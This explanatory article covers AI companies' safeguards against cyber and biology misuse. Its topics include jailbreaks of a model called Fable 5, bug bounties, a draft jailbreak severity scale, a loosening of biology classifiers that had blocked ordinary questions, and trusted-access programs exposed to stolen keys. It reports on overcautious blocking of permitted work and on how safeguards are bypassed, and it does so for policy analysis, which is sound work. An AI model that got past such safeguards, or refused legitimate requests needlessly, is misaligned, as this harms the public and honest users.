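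Others thought the safeguards had failed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Readers connected this with a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, and one replied that the bypass meant little because most users lacked his experience and techniques. That reader had a point about casual adversaries, but it would no longer apply if someone published a jailbreak that anyone could copy. Those who thought the safeguards had failed were also treating every bypass as equal. Anthropic had said at launch that no model was likely to resist all jailbreaks, and at the end of June it still knew of no universal one for Fable 5. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks did not produce one either.

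Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

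If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the new classifier now blocks more requests from honest programmers to prevent something that gave attackers nothing new. It may have done more to restore the government's confidence than to hinder attackers.

### Paying people to report jailbreaks

Anthropic also invited security researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that passes reports of security flaws to companies. Anthropic's earlier bug bounty paid $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak could earn $520 an hour.

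The bounty is good pay for a hobbyist, but a novice with the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow for could offer more. It works best on people who would rather not sell to criminals anyway, and it helps only if the company acts on the reports quickly. Anthropic expected that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that a jailbreak exposing a basic weakness might take weeks or months to fix. An attacker who needs months of advice would probably lose access before finishing if the fix took days, but perhaps not if it took weeks or months.

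### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In June, neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed way to say how bad Amazon's jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

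- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level results, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work and skill with language models someone needs to turn a known jailbreak into an attack.
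- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took specialists months and that they have kept confidential gets zero.

The last two axes largely determine whether a casual adversary could use the jailbreak. A determined adversary can make up for low scores on both with time and skill, so capability gain and breadth matter more for that person.

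Anthropic adds the four scores together. Each level on the scale is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If every point also multiplies harm by the same factor, adding points is equivalent to multiplying the quantities that determine expected harm, such as the number of attacks and the damage each does. For example, if one point meant three times the harm, a jailbreak with two more points would be nine times as serious.

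A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

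Amazon's jailbreak would presumably also score zero under this rule, if Anthropic's tests on weaker models were sound. The rule therefore benefits Anthropic, although Amazon is helping to draft the standard. It is still a sensible way to decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak, because fixing one that gives attackers nothing new mostly inconveniences honest users.

The scale compares a jailbreak with today's tools, while the companies' thresholds for weapons compare a model with the tools of 2021 or 2023. A company that applied both methods to the same kind of harm could find that a model needed strong safeguards but that a jailbreak defeating them was unimportant, because an open-weight model had since become as capable.

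Discoverability can also change suddenly. A confidential jailbreak scores zero on that axis until someone leaks it, and then it gets the maximum score. A company that waited for the score to rise before starting a repair would miss the period when a repair could do the most good. The draft partly allows for this, since people can raise the final level above the calculated one but never lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

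### Loosening the biology blocks

Fable 5's margin was even wider in biology than in cybersecurity. Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere, and its classifiers could not yet separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones precisely enough. Anthropic therefore blocked nearly all biology questions at launch. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would have inconvenienced programmers and everyone else too.

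With advice from internal and external experts, the company then spent several weeks rewriting the rules that its biology classifier learns from and describing harmless uses in detail. It retrained the classifier on new examples and released it on August 7. The new version cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by 85 percent. This should mostly help doctors, nurses, and people asking about symptoms, test results or schoolwork.

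That figure does not measure whether more harmful requests now get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions, but did not give a comparable figure for the ones it missed. A persistent novice might gain a little from the change by asking textbook questions that the old classifier would have blocked. However, most of that material is in libraries, and Claude Opus 5, which now answers the blocked requests, could probably have explained it too.

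The weaker model had improved by then, since Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 for these requests. Anthropic has also introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. In November, it added Claude Mythos 5.2 to the models that approved researchers can apply to use. The public classifiers can stay strict on virology and toxicology with less harm to science if most people who need those subjects can get an exemption.

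Critics disagree about whether Anthropic is too cautious in biology or not cautious enough, but both sides criticize its evidence. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* accuses the company of fear-mongering and of making strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence, which could lead governments to restrict useful research. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an analysis of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, suggests that the company may have understated the risk. It criticizes the assessment for relying largely on subjective evidence. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent review of the chemical and biological risks, although the company had given outsiders a near-final model to check for other dangers. An independent review would help address both complaints.

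### Who gets trusted access

OpenAI's program for cybersecurity, called Daybreak, has two levels above ordinary use. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, studying malware and responding to intrusions. Daybreak Red is for people whose authorized work includes breaking into systems, and it comes with models that OpenAI trained for the purpose. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login:

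| Access | Who can apply | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue hardly changes the result for these requests because it removes the filters around the model but not the model's own refusals. It helps more with ordinary defensive work that the filters would have blocked by mistake. The gap between Blue and Red is even wider on the newest models. According to OpenAI, Blue users get the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as the public does, and only Red users get fewer refusals.

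Individuals who want Blue must be adults with a paid plan, pass the identity check, and use a physical security key. OpenAI also considers their intended use, the risk, and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity in general, so it may still turn down an applicant who meets every formal requirement. Organizations may go through an organization-wide review by OpenAI instead of individual identity checks. Approved users must turn on the extra abilities before using them, and may not resell them or pass them on to customers.

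Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program as well as one for life sciences. When Anthropic first exempted some users from its weapons classifiers in 2025, its staff checked by hand whether each organization was legitimate, followed the company's policies and kept its information secure. Security matters because a careless organization can accidentally give an attacker access.

A stolen account with trusted access is worth far more to a criminal than an ordinary one, because its safeguards are already reduced. The physical key should stop a thief who has only a password, but it does less to protect the API keys that software uses, which criminals already steal and resell. OpenAI therefore accepts requests for its most specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, only from internet addresses the customer has registered. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch criminal markets for leaked keys, especially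 those of exempt organizations.

Some thefts are still likely. If 500 organizations had trusted access and each had a 1 percent chance per year of having a working key stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be more than 99 percent. Companies therefore need to keep monitoring users after approving them, which also offers some protection against insiders with genuine credentials.

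Vetting also shuts out honest people who lack the right employer. An independent researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software can apply for Blue but, apart from rare exceptions, not for Red. The rules are tighter in biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. A scientist at a small laboratory or a university in a poor country may be much less likely to get an answer about a virus than one at a large drug company, even with an equally good reason to ask.

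Admitting more of these people would also increase the risk of theft. If ten times as many organizations had access and each still had a 1 percent chance of losing a key in a given year, the expected number losing one would rise from five a year to 50. The increase would probably be larger, since small organizations can usually spend less on security. A company could reduce this risk by giving smaller applicants access only to the abilities their project needs, for a limited time and with closer monitoring. That would take more staff time per user than approving one large company with thousands of employees.
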